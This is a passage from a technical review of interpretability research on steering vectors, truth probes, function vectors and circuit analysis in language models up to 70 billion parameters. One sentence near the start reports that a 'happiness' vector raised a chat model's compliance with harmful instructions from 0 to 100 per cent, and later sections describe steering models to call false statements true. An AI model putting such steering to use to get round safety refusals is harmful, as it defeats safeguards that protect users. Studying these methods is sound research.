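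Some effects were much cruder. Adding a vector for happiness to the 13-billion-parameter chat model raised its compliance with harmful instructions from 0 to 100 per cent, while a vector for sadness left it at 0. Others were more specific. The researchers built a vector for memorised text from the opening lines of famous books, and subtracted it while a 13-billion-parameter model completed well-known quotations. The share of quotations the model reproduced exactly fell from 89.3 to 37.9 per cent. A random vector lowered it only to about 87 per cent, so the size of the drop depended on the vector's direction.

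They also returned to TruthfulQA, this time to raise the model's own standard score. At 13 billion parameters, adding a fixed reading vector raised the score from 35.9 to 42.4 per cent. Adding what they called a contrast vector raised it to 54.0 per cent, but more than tripled the computing needed for each answer. They computed this vector afresh for each question by running the model once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, then taking the difference between the two runs. To reduce the computing needed, they trained small additional weight matrices to imitate the contrast vector's effect, which gave a score of 47.5 per cent. Their version of the method of Turner and colleagues scored 38.8 per cent.

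Every steering result for which Zou and colleagues state a model size comes from a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They demonstrated a lie detector on a 33-billion-parameter version of Vicuna by summing readings from its middle 20 layers at each token, but they did not steer that model either.

The other well-known steering papers of 2023 also used models with no more than 13 billion parameters. Turner and colleagues measured the wedding effect in GPT-2 XL, and Li and colleagues shifted the outputs of selected attention heads in 7-billion-parameter models. In December, Rimsky and colleagues posted *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which averaged the differences over many pairs of prompts instead of relying on one. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2.

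### Two directions for truth

A direction that classifies accurately can be useless for steering. Zou and colleagues found this in their utility experiments on a 13-billion-parameter model. Of the directions they compared, the one from logistic regression was the most accurate at telling good situations from bad ones, but strengthening or suppressing it had little or no effect on the model's behaviour. Marks and Tegmark explained how this can happen and proposed a simpler probe.

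Suppose a model represents truth along the direction $(1, 0)$, with $t = 1$ for a true statement and $t = -1$ for a false one. Suppose it also represents an unrelated feature, perhaps the formality of the wording, along $(1, 1)$ with a strength $f$ that varies a lot. The activation for a statement is then $(t + f,\ f)$. A classifier has to subtract the second number from the first to recover $t$ whatever the value of $f$, so logistic regression will settle near the direction $(1, -1)$. This direction is right for reading truth but wrong for steering, because it equals $2 \times (1, 0) - (1, 1)$. Adding it to a false statement's activation changes $t$ from $-1$ to $1$ but also reduces the formality $f$ by 1.

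The alternative is to average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

If formality is the same on average in both groups, it cancels out, leaving $(2, 0)$, which lies exactly along the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark called this mass-mean probing, after a step in the steering method of Li and colleagues. The vector resembles the one Turner and colleagues used, but it is computed from averages over a whole dataset instead of from two prompts. Marks and Tegmark corrected the probe for overlap with other features when they tested it on more statements of the kind it had come from, but not when they tested it on new topics or used the vector for steering.

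The datasets used simple statements so that nobody could dispute which were true. One set was about which countries cities are in ("The city of Zagreb is in Japan"), another compared numbers, and a third translated Spanish words. Other sets contained negations, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by learning, for instance, which cities go with which countries. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly. This suggests that the probes were detecting truth, since the two sets seem to have little else in common.

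To test whether the model used the direction, Marks and Tegmark gave it a Spanish translation marked false, another marked true, and then an unmarked one, and recorded the probability that the next word was "TRUE" minus the probability that it was "FALSE". Call the average of this difference $PD^+$ for true statements and $PD^-$ for false ones. They then added $\theta$ to the false statements, at a small group of positions and layers that they had located by patching, and measured the new average $PD^-_*$. They had scaled $\theta$ so that, according to the probe, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. The normalised indirect effect is

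$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

Suppose the difference averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones. If the intervention raises the average for false statements to 0.2, it closes 0.6 of the 1.0 gap between the two averages, so the effect is 0.6. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labelled true ones. The opposite experiment subtracted $\theta$ from true statements and swapped the roles of the two averages.

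Each cell in the table below lists the effect of making the model treat false statements as true, followed by the effect of making it treat true statements as false. All the results are for Spanish translations, which none of the truth probes were trained on.

| Training statements | Probe | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.89 |
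| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.61, 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Mass-mean | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.54, 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.66, 1.03 |
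| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.18, 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.27 |

At 13 billion parameters, the difference-of-means probe works far better than logistic regression. When used to make the model treat false statements as true, it covers 65 per cent of the gap on average across the four sets about truth, compared with 20 per cent for logistic regression. At 70 billion, the averages are 68 and 58 per cent, and logistic regression is slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false. The advice to prefer differences of means therefore rests mainly on smaller models. The difference may be smaller at 70 billion because larger models represent truth as a more general concept, leaving fewer accidental features for a probe to pick up. Marks and Tegmark suggested this to explain why probes generalise better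 in larger models, but didn't apply it to the interventions.

The vector in the last row was trained on texts that differ only in whether the final word is one the model would expect. Yet at 70 billion parameters, it makes the model treat false statements as true about as effectively as the average truth vector does. Marks and Tegmark pointed out that true translations are also much more probable as text than false ones, with a correlation of 0.95, so part of the effect may come from probability. The last row's vector is much weaker at making the model treat true statements as false, where it covers 27 per cent of the gap and the truth vectors cover nearly all of it. The table shows that the truth vectors change the model's answers, but it is less certain that they do so by acting on truth rather than probability.

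### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues looked for the model's internal representation of a task that the prompt demonstrated but didn't name, as in their lists of countries and capitals.

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" first tested something close to ordinary steering. The researchers averaged the residual stream at the last token over many prompts that demonstrated a task, then added that average while the model processed a single word with no examples. In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, adding the average for the opposites task at one layer produced the right word 24.3 per cent of the time. The average evidently contained information about the task, mixed with a lot of other information.

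To isolate it, they turned to patching. For each attention head, they computed its average output $\bar{a}$ over correct demonstrations of the task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that France might go with Lima and Japan with Rome, which usually prevents the model from working out what to do. While the model processed a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, they replaced the output $a$ of one head with its average and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

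$$\mathrm{CIE} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. They repeated this for every head, averaged over tasks and prompts, and kept the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J these mostly attend to the answers in the examples. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the selected heads on that task:

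$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

with $\mathcal{A}$ the set of selected heads. From then on the procedure is plain addition, at the final token and about a third of the way up the model, which in Llama 2 70B means layer 26 of 80.

Function vectors, which relied on patching, worked much better than simple averages of the stream. Across six tasks in GPT-J with no examples in the prompt, the averages raised accuracy from 5.5 to 9.5 per cent, while function vectors raised it to 57.5 per cent. Todd and colleagues do not report the same comparison for the 70-billion-parameter model. In that model, the function vector had a large effect on prompts without examples, and it raised accuracy on shuffled prompts from 52.3 to 96.5 per cent. Accuracy on shuffled prompts was high even without the vector because a model can sometimes guess the task from wrong examples, such as when every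 answer is a capital city but not the correct one.

Those percentages count only questions the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples. This is a sensible way to test whether the vector can replace the examples, but it makes accuracy look higher than it would be on all questions. Todd and colleagues found similar results when they included the rest. They also tried 34 further tasks on Llama 2 70B, where the vectors brought average accuracy to 93.5 per cent on shuffled prompts and 74.2 per cent with no examples. On some tasks, such as translation from English to French, the vector helped but accuracy stayed low.

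"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" tested more demanding uses of its vectors mostly on GPT-J. A vector for opposites still worked with 20 different prompt formats and in ordinary sentences. Vectors could also be combined by arithmetic. Adding the vectors for "copy the last item" and "name the capital of the first item", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item", produced a vector for "name the capital of the last country in this list". The combined vector gave the right answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for ten worked examples in the prompt. The same method failed for translation into French, where the combined vector was right 6 per cent of the time and the worked examples 45 per cent.

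### What researchers could leave unexplained

All four groups knew what property they were looking for before they examined the model. They had coordinates, true and false statements, or a list of tasks, and they needed examples that differed in that property. These could be pairs of opposite instructions, as in the work of Zou and colleagues, or just the names of places in different locations. The examples didn't depend on the model's size, so Gurnee and Tegmark used the same place names for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Marks and Tegmark also reused their statements across model sizes.

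Researchers also had to choose where to read or write activations. They usually used the last token of a name, a statement or a prompt, and chose the layer by trying several or by a rule of thumb. A larger model has more layers to try and takes more compute to run, but the search is the same, and a script can do it.

None of the groups had to say what any particular component does. Todd and colleagues came closest, since they ranked individual attention heads by patching, as circuit researchers do. They used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and chose 100 for Llama 2 70B to keep the proportion roughly constant. They could add heads without finding out what each one contributed, whereas a person tracing a circuit would have had to examine them.

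## Tests of whether probes and steering vectors do what is claimed

A probe counts as successful if it scores well on examples left out of its training, and a steering vector if it changes the output as intended. A circuit must also explain how the model produces the output. Researchers may have applied probing and steering to models with 70 billion parameters early partly because these methods had to meet a lower standard. Stricter tests later found that some accurate probes had directions with no effect on the output, and that some effective steering vectors did not represent quite what their names suggested. Most of these tests used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the results apply only indirectly to Llama 2 70B.

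### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the model and how much from the probe itself. If the activations still identify each word, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any labelling of the words, even one unrelated to what the model has learned.

Hewitt and Liang used the example of part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the activation for "dog" and should answer "noun". For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged "adverb". No language model could have learned these tags from text, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which tag goes with which word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy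 on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe has found the intended property or something incidental.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3 on the real tags and 92.8 on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the hidden-layer probe did slightly better on the random version than on the real one. Accuracy was also an unreliable measure of where ELMo stores grammatical information. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but 5.4 points more selective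 on the second.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepted that probes need a baseline but objected to using the control task as one. The control task always gives a word the same tag, so the best model for it is a lookup table. Natural language does not work that way, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English.

Memorisation is a fairly small concern for the 2023 studies because they used linear probes or even simpler methods. Zou and colleagues usually built a reading vector from at most 128 stimuli, which leaves little room for memorising. Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the training data, which checks for much the same problem as a control task does.

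Researchers still use control probes, with labels adapted to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat the control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position, though again only in small models.

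### How clean the interventions are

A probe can pass a control task and still detect a property that the rest of the model doesn't use. Intervening on that property partly tests whether the model uses it, provided that the intervention changes the whole property and nothing else.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues measured how well six methods change one property that a model represents without disturbing others. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where it should prefer "locks" to "lock" because "boy" is singular, and "keys" is irrelevant. A good intervention would make the activation represent a plural subject without disturbing the information about "keys".

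To check this, the researchers trained separate validation probes on data that the interventions had not used. Completeness, $C$, is how closely the validation probe's reading of the subject matches the intended one. Selectivity, $S$, here means how little the reading of the other noun changes, which is not what Hewitt and Liang meant by the word. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

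A method that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its low completeness reduces $R$. The table gives the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches the value, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
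| AutoAttack | Switches the value, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Switches the value, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers. INLP projects the activation so that the classifiers can no longer detect whether the subject is singular or plural, while AlterRep moves the activation across their decision boundary. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal, as in INLP, does badly because it has no counterpart in language. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a normal sentence, but no English noun is neither singular nor plural, so removal produces activations unlike any the validation probes were trained on. At most settings, AlterRep also cut BERT's accuracy in choosing the verb from 98.6 per cent to almost zero, as one would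 expect if BERT uses the subject's number.

Adding a steering vector is more like AlterRep, and projecting a direction out is more like INLP. However, AlterRep was the most reliable method only in the last three of BERT's 12 layers. The non-linear methods did better in the first nine, and researchers usually steer well before the end of a model, as Todd and colleagues did.

The experiment is weak evidence about Llama 2 70B, which is more than 200 times larger than BERT, because it tested one grammatical property in one model and doesn't show how the result changes with model size. It also uses probes to score the interventions, so an error in these validation probes would affect the scores.

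### Accurate probes that do not steer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that in a 26-layer model, a logistic regression probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. The paper argues that a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always contains some direction that separates two sets of examples, so a probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the direction it finds. Steering works where the concept lines up with the matrix that turns the model's activations into words.

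In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (September 2026), Davide and Collovà removed a probe's direction from Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English, when it was giving wrong answers. They wrote false versions of 25 facts and worked each into prompts in five different ways. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly. They called 25 of these answers suppressed, because the right name was still among the ten strongest candidates when they translated the activations of layers 19 to 29 into vocabulary scores. In 18 of these suppressed cases, the prompt took the falsehood for granted while asking about something else, such as the number of inhabitants of "London, capital of France".

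They also trained a logistic regression probe on 640 prompts about other facts to tell true premises from false ones. Its accuracy was 0.77 at layer 10. Removing the probe's direction restored none of the 25 suppressed answers and changed the output in only three cases. Removing the direction for the false name instead corrected the answer in 11 cases and made it worse in three. Removing a random direction corrected none.

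Davide and Collovà conclude that a property can be linearly decodable without controlling the model's output. That is surely right in general, but this experiment is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The probe's accuracy of 0.77 comes from layer 10, but they removed the direction in layers 19 to 29, where the probe was only about 0.61 accurate. It is also unclear why removal should have helped. If the direction represents that a premise is false, removing it might make the falsehood harder to detect. Strengthening the direction would have been a more informative test. The experiment also covered only 25 cases, most of them of one type, in one model with 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the problem grows or shrinks at 70 billion.

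Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, got nearly the opposite result. They asked five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple factual statements, and searched for a direction whose removal would make the models deny true ones. Removing a single direction flipped 98.6 to 100 per cent of the correct answers. The result probably differs from the Minerva experiment's because Davide and Collovà's probe learned to classify, whereas Yu and colleagues optimised their direction to change the answer without changing replies to unrelated instructions.

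Their direction might not represent truth, though. The right answer to a true statement in this test is always "Yes", so a direction that only makes "Yes" more likely would also pass. They also found that truth can have more than one direction. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, mixtures of up to five perpendicular directions flipped every answer, while in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 the share of answers flipped fell to 27 per cent with five. Larger models seem to have more directions that work, at least up to 14 billion parameters.

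### When steering vectors fail

An average effect can hide many individual failures. Braun (2025) looked for the reasons for such failures in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis submitted in June 2025 and posted in February 2026.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun and colleagues averaged the activation differences over 250 pairs of answers at layer 13, as Rimsky and colleagues had done, and tested the resulting vector on 500 other questions. They measured the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. Steering often lowered this difference on individual questions, pushing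 the model the wrong way, even though it raised the difference on average for all seven ways of writing the training prompts.

Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours a vector could steer. One is how well the individual differences agree with their average, which is the steering vector. Suppose two pairs of answers give the differences $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$. Their average is $(1, 0)$, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with it, so the vector describes both pairs well. The differences $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ have the same average, but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the same vector describes both pairs poorly.

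The other measure is how well the two kinds of answer separate along the steering vector. Braun projected the activations onto it and calculated

$$d' = \frac{|m^+ - m^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where $m^+$ and $m^-$ are the means of the two groups and $s_+$ and $s_-$ their standard deviations. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, $d'$ is 1 and they overlap a lot. A classifier that is free to use another direction might still separate them.

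Across the 36 sets, steering tended to have larger effects and backfire on fewer questions when either measure was higher. Braun concludes that steering fails when the model does not represent the behaviour along one coherent direction. The evidence is a correlation in a single model, but the measures take little compute, and anyone could apply them to a 70-billion-parameter model before trying to steer it.

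The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are easier to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* compared five Pythia models. The number of concepts it could steer rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, but there was no further gain above 2.8 billion. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and two other methods on as many as 36 models from 14 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Many of the models did not improve when steered, and some got worse. These results are not specific to the largest models, but they make success on one 70-billion-parameter model a weak reason to expect success on another.

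### Function vectors in other formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) ran the most direct test at this size, using Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. They tested whether a function vector for opposites represents the idea of an opposite or something tied to the prompts it came from. They wrote prompts for seven such concepts in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

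Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Opiełka and colleagues then looked for attention heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a concept, regardless of format. They summed the outputs of the best of these heads and called the results concept vectors.

They compared the two with prompts that mixed examples of a concept with translations into French. Given "salty" after a mixture of opposites and translations, the 70-billion-parameter Llama assigned 49 per cent of the probability to the beginning of the French word for salty and 2 per cent to "sweet". The table shows which output's probability rose most, in percentage points, after they added each vector for opposites.

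| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", 56 | "sweet", 49 |
| Open questions in French | Beginnings of two French words for "sweet", 31 and 27 | "sweet", 54 |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, 53 | "sweet", 35 |

The function vector from French prompts makes the model give an opposite in French, and the one from multiple-choice prompts makes it mostly output the bracket that comes before an answer letter. These results narrow Todd and colleagues' claim. The vector can set a task, but it also carries the format of its examples. Concept vectors are more consistent but cannot replace function vectors, because they had almost no effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the concept.

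This failure also occurs at 70 billion parameters, and on one measure it is worse there. Function vectors from French prompts made French answers much more likely in the two larger models but hardly affected the smaller ones. The overlap between the two sets of heads shows no such trend with model size. The top 100 heads of each kind had 28 in common in the smaller Llama and 6 in the larger one, but the larger one has five times as many heads, so the overlap in both is about three times what chance would produce.

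### The standard that the 2023 results met

In models with 70 billion parameters, Gurnee and Tegmark's map and Zou and colleagues' direction for truthfulness met only the first standard, a reading of the model's activations. Todd and colleagues' function vectors and Marks and Tegmark's later results met the second, confirmation by intervention, but none of the four groups met the third.

Lower demands therefore explain part of the early success, because the two sets of readings became well known without any reported intervention at that size. They do not explain the function vectors, which had to change the large model's answers. They also do not explain who came first, since circuit researchers had already met the second standard at about this size. They probably help explain why three groups could publish within three months of Llama 2's release.

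Circuit claims also fail tests. Lieberum and colleagues described what Chinchilla's most important heads respond to, but their description was only partly correct. The problem with function vectors also concerns circuit research, because Todd and colleagues chose the heads by activation patching. Patching correctly found heads that drive the answer, but it did not reveal that these heads' output depends on the prompt's format.

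## Circuit analysis by hand in GPT-2 small and in Chinchilla 70B

To trace a circuit by hand, researchers usually start at the model's output, find the components that produce it, and then look for the components that feed into those. Wang, Variengien and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Eight months later, Lieberum and colleagues tried it on Chinchilla, which has 5,120. They had access to the model but did not finish the circuit.

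### The indirect-object task

Wang and colleagues studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", the indirect object. A model can get the right answer by finding all the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects, putting the two names in either order.

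They measured performance by the difference between the scores of the two names. The model converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities, and a difference of $d$ makes one name $e^d$ times as probable as the other. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35 to 1. It scored the right name higher in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

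The researchers removed a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". The average still reflects the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but not which name occurs twice, because no name is repeated in those sentences.

### Path patching

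An attention head computes a query at the current position and compares it with a key at each position up to that point. It attends most to the positions whose keys have the largest dot product with the query, and copies information, called values, from them. One head can therefore influence another by changing the other head's query, keys or values.

Ordinary activation patching combines a head's direct effect on the logits with its indirect effects through later heads. Suppose head A adds 2 to the right name's logit and also causes a later head B to subtract 1.5. Patching A changes the logit by only 0.5, so A looks unimportant, although its direct effect is 2.

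Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure a head's direct effect on a receiver, such as the final output or another head's query. They ran the model on an original sentence and on a version with three different names. They then ran the original again, giving the chosen head its output from the three-name version and holding every other head at its original output, so that the change could not reach the receiver through another head. They recorded the value that arrived at the receiver. In a last run, they inserted that value and measured the change in the logit difference, averaging over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

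The researchers began with the final output as the receiver. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 raised the logit difference directly and attended strongly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To test whether these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

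Next they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found four in layers 7 and 8. When they patched these four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The four heads, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), send two signals: which name is repeated, and where it first occurred. By patching in outputs from sentences in which the signals were altered, the researchers found that the logit difference was roughly

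$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,n$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. Similarly, $n$ is 1 for the original name signal, −1 for a reversed one and 0 for one from an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model's output now favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

Another round of path patching, with the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver, led to heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

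| Class | Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Last word | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Last word | Copy "Mary" to the output |
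| Negative name mover | 2 | Last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Last word | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers to check that they had not missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had taken over their function. They suspected that backup heads result from dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Backup heads make circuits harder to trace, because removing a component can change what the rest of the model does.

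### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

They tested the circuit against three criteria. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the output of every head outside the circuit $C$ is replaced by its average, and let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference for the whole model.

A circuit $C$ is faithful to a model $M$ if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. Here the difference was 0.46 and $F(M)$ was 3.56, so the circuit's score was 87 per cent of the model's.

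Faithfulness is not enough if a model has two independent routes to an answer. A circuit that contains only one route can still do the task. If someone then removes that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model carries on. Completeness therefore requires that

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every set of components $K$ in the circuit, where $\setminus K$ means that the set has been removed. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. They then searched for bad cases by adding heads to $K$ one at a time, each time choosing from a random handful the head that widened the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes,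 and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

Minimality requires every head $v$ to make a difference in at least one situation. There has to be some set $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. With three of the four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit still had a logit difference of 1.01 in one case, and removing the fourth reduced it to 0.24. Every head passed, but for two of the backup heads the change was only from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1 per cent of the model's full difference.

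A circuit with half as many heads was about as faithful as the full one. Random removals showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. The full circuit had passed that test, but the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those later layers together changed the logit difference to −1.1. The heads evidently depend on MLP processing that the study did not explain.

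The explanation did lead to a useful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small chose the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. They admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

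Even the 87 per cent figure depends on measurement choices that look minor. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, remeasured the circuit in several ways. When they cut individual connections instead of replacing whole heads, the scores rose. In one version the median was well above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit alone favoured the right name more than the full model did. The scores fell when they replaced activations at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit.

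The circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 out of 2.5, or 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average to 137.5. Miller and colleagues also found a wide spread between prompts, so a circuit that matches the model on average can be far off on single sentences. They argued that the method of removal partly defines the task. Setting outputs to zero tests whether the circuit includes the decision to produce a name at all, while replacing them with their averages treats that decision as already made.

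The account of the best-known circuit in a small model therefore outlined the whole path from input to output, but its own tests had exposed large gaps. It is fairer to judge the Chinchilla study against that incomplete account than against a finished explanation.

### A task that needed the large model

Lieberum and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of about 16,000 exam-style questions on subjects from biology to accounting. Each prompt gave a question and four options labelled (A) to (D), and ended with "Answer: (", so that the next token should be a letter. They compared three sizes of Chinchilla, scoring the models either by the letter they preferred or by the option text they preferred:

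| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter model seems to have learned some of the answers but can't connect them to letters. The researchers confirmed this with questions that require no knowledge, such as which option matches a given fragment of a word. Only the 70-billion-parameter model did better than chance.

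So nobody could have worked out the circuit in a smaller model from this family first. Lieberum and colleagues doubted that the task is inherently hard, and thought multiple-choice questions were probably just rare in the training data. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) later supported this view in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, where they found that a Qwen 2.5 model with only 1.5 billion parameters did well above chance on three multiple-choice tests.

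Lieberum and colleagues used six subjects in which Chinchilla did particularly well. They studied only how the model turns an answer into a letter, not how it arrives at the answer.

### Direct logit attribution

Path patching from every head to the output would have taken a very large number of runs. They used a shortcut instead. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate each component's direct contribution to the logits separately. If $f$ is the component's output at the last token and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final stream into logits, the contribution is

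$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}}\,W_U f$$

where RMS is the root mean square of the final stream, by which the model divides before applying the matrix. The calculation treats this number as fixed. A single ordinary run on a prompt then gives the direct contributions of all 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers.

They calculated each component's net effect by subtracting its average contribution to the logits of the four letters from its contribution to the logit of the correct one. Suppose A is correct, and a head adds 3 to the logit of A and 1 to each of the others. Its average contribution is 1.5, so its net effect is 3 - 1.5 = 1.5. An MLP layer that adds 2 to all four logits has a net effect of zero, even though it may be what makes the model answer with a letter. The measure leaves out such components by design, since the aim was to find out how the model chooses between the letters.

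Just 45 components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80 per cent of the positive direct effect averaged over 128 prompts. They made up less than 1 per cent of the model's components.

The researchers then patched each of the 45 components separately to measure its total effect, including effects that pass through later components. The total effects matched the direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and almost all 45 had a negative total effect on prompts where B was the correct answer. The researchers had no satisfactory explanation for either result. Some components had no effect on a typical prompt but a large effect on a few. The researchers had considered using total effects to eliminate false positives, but gave up because the results were so variable.

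Patching all 45 components together worked much better. This meant running Chinchilla on one question while replacing the components' outputs with those from a question with a different correct letter. The model then usually gave the second question's letter, with nearly the accuracy and confidence it had when it processed that question normally.

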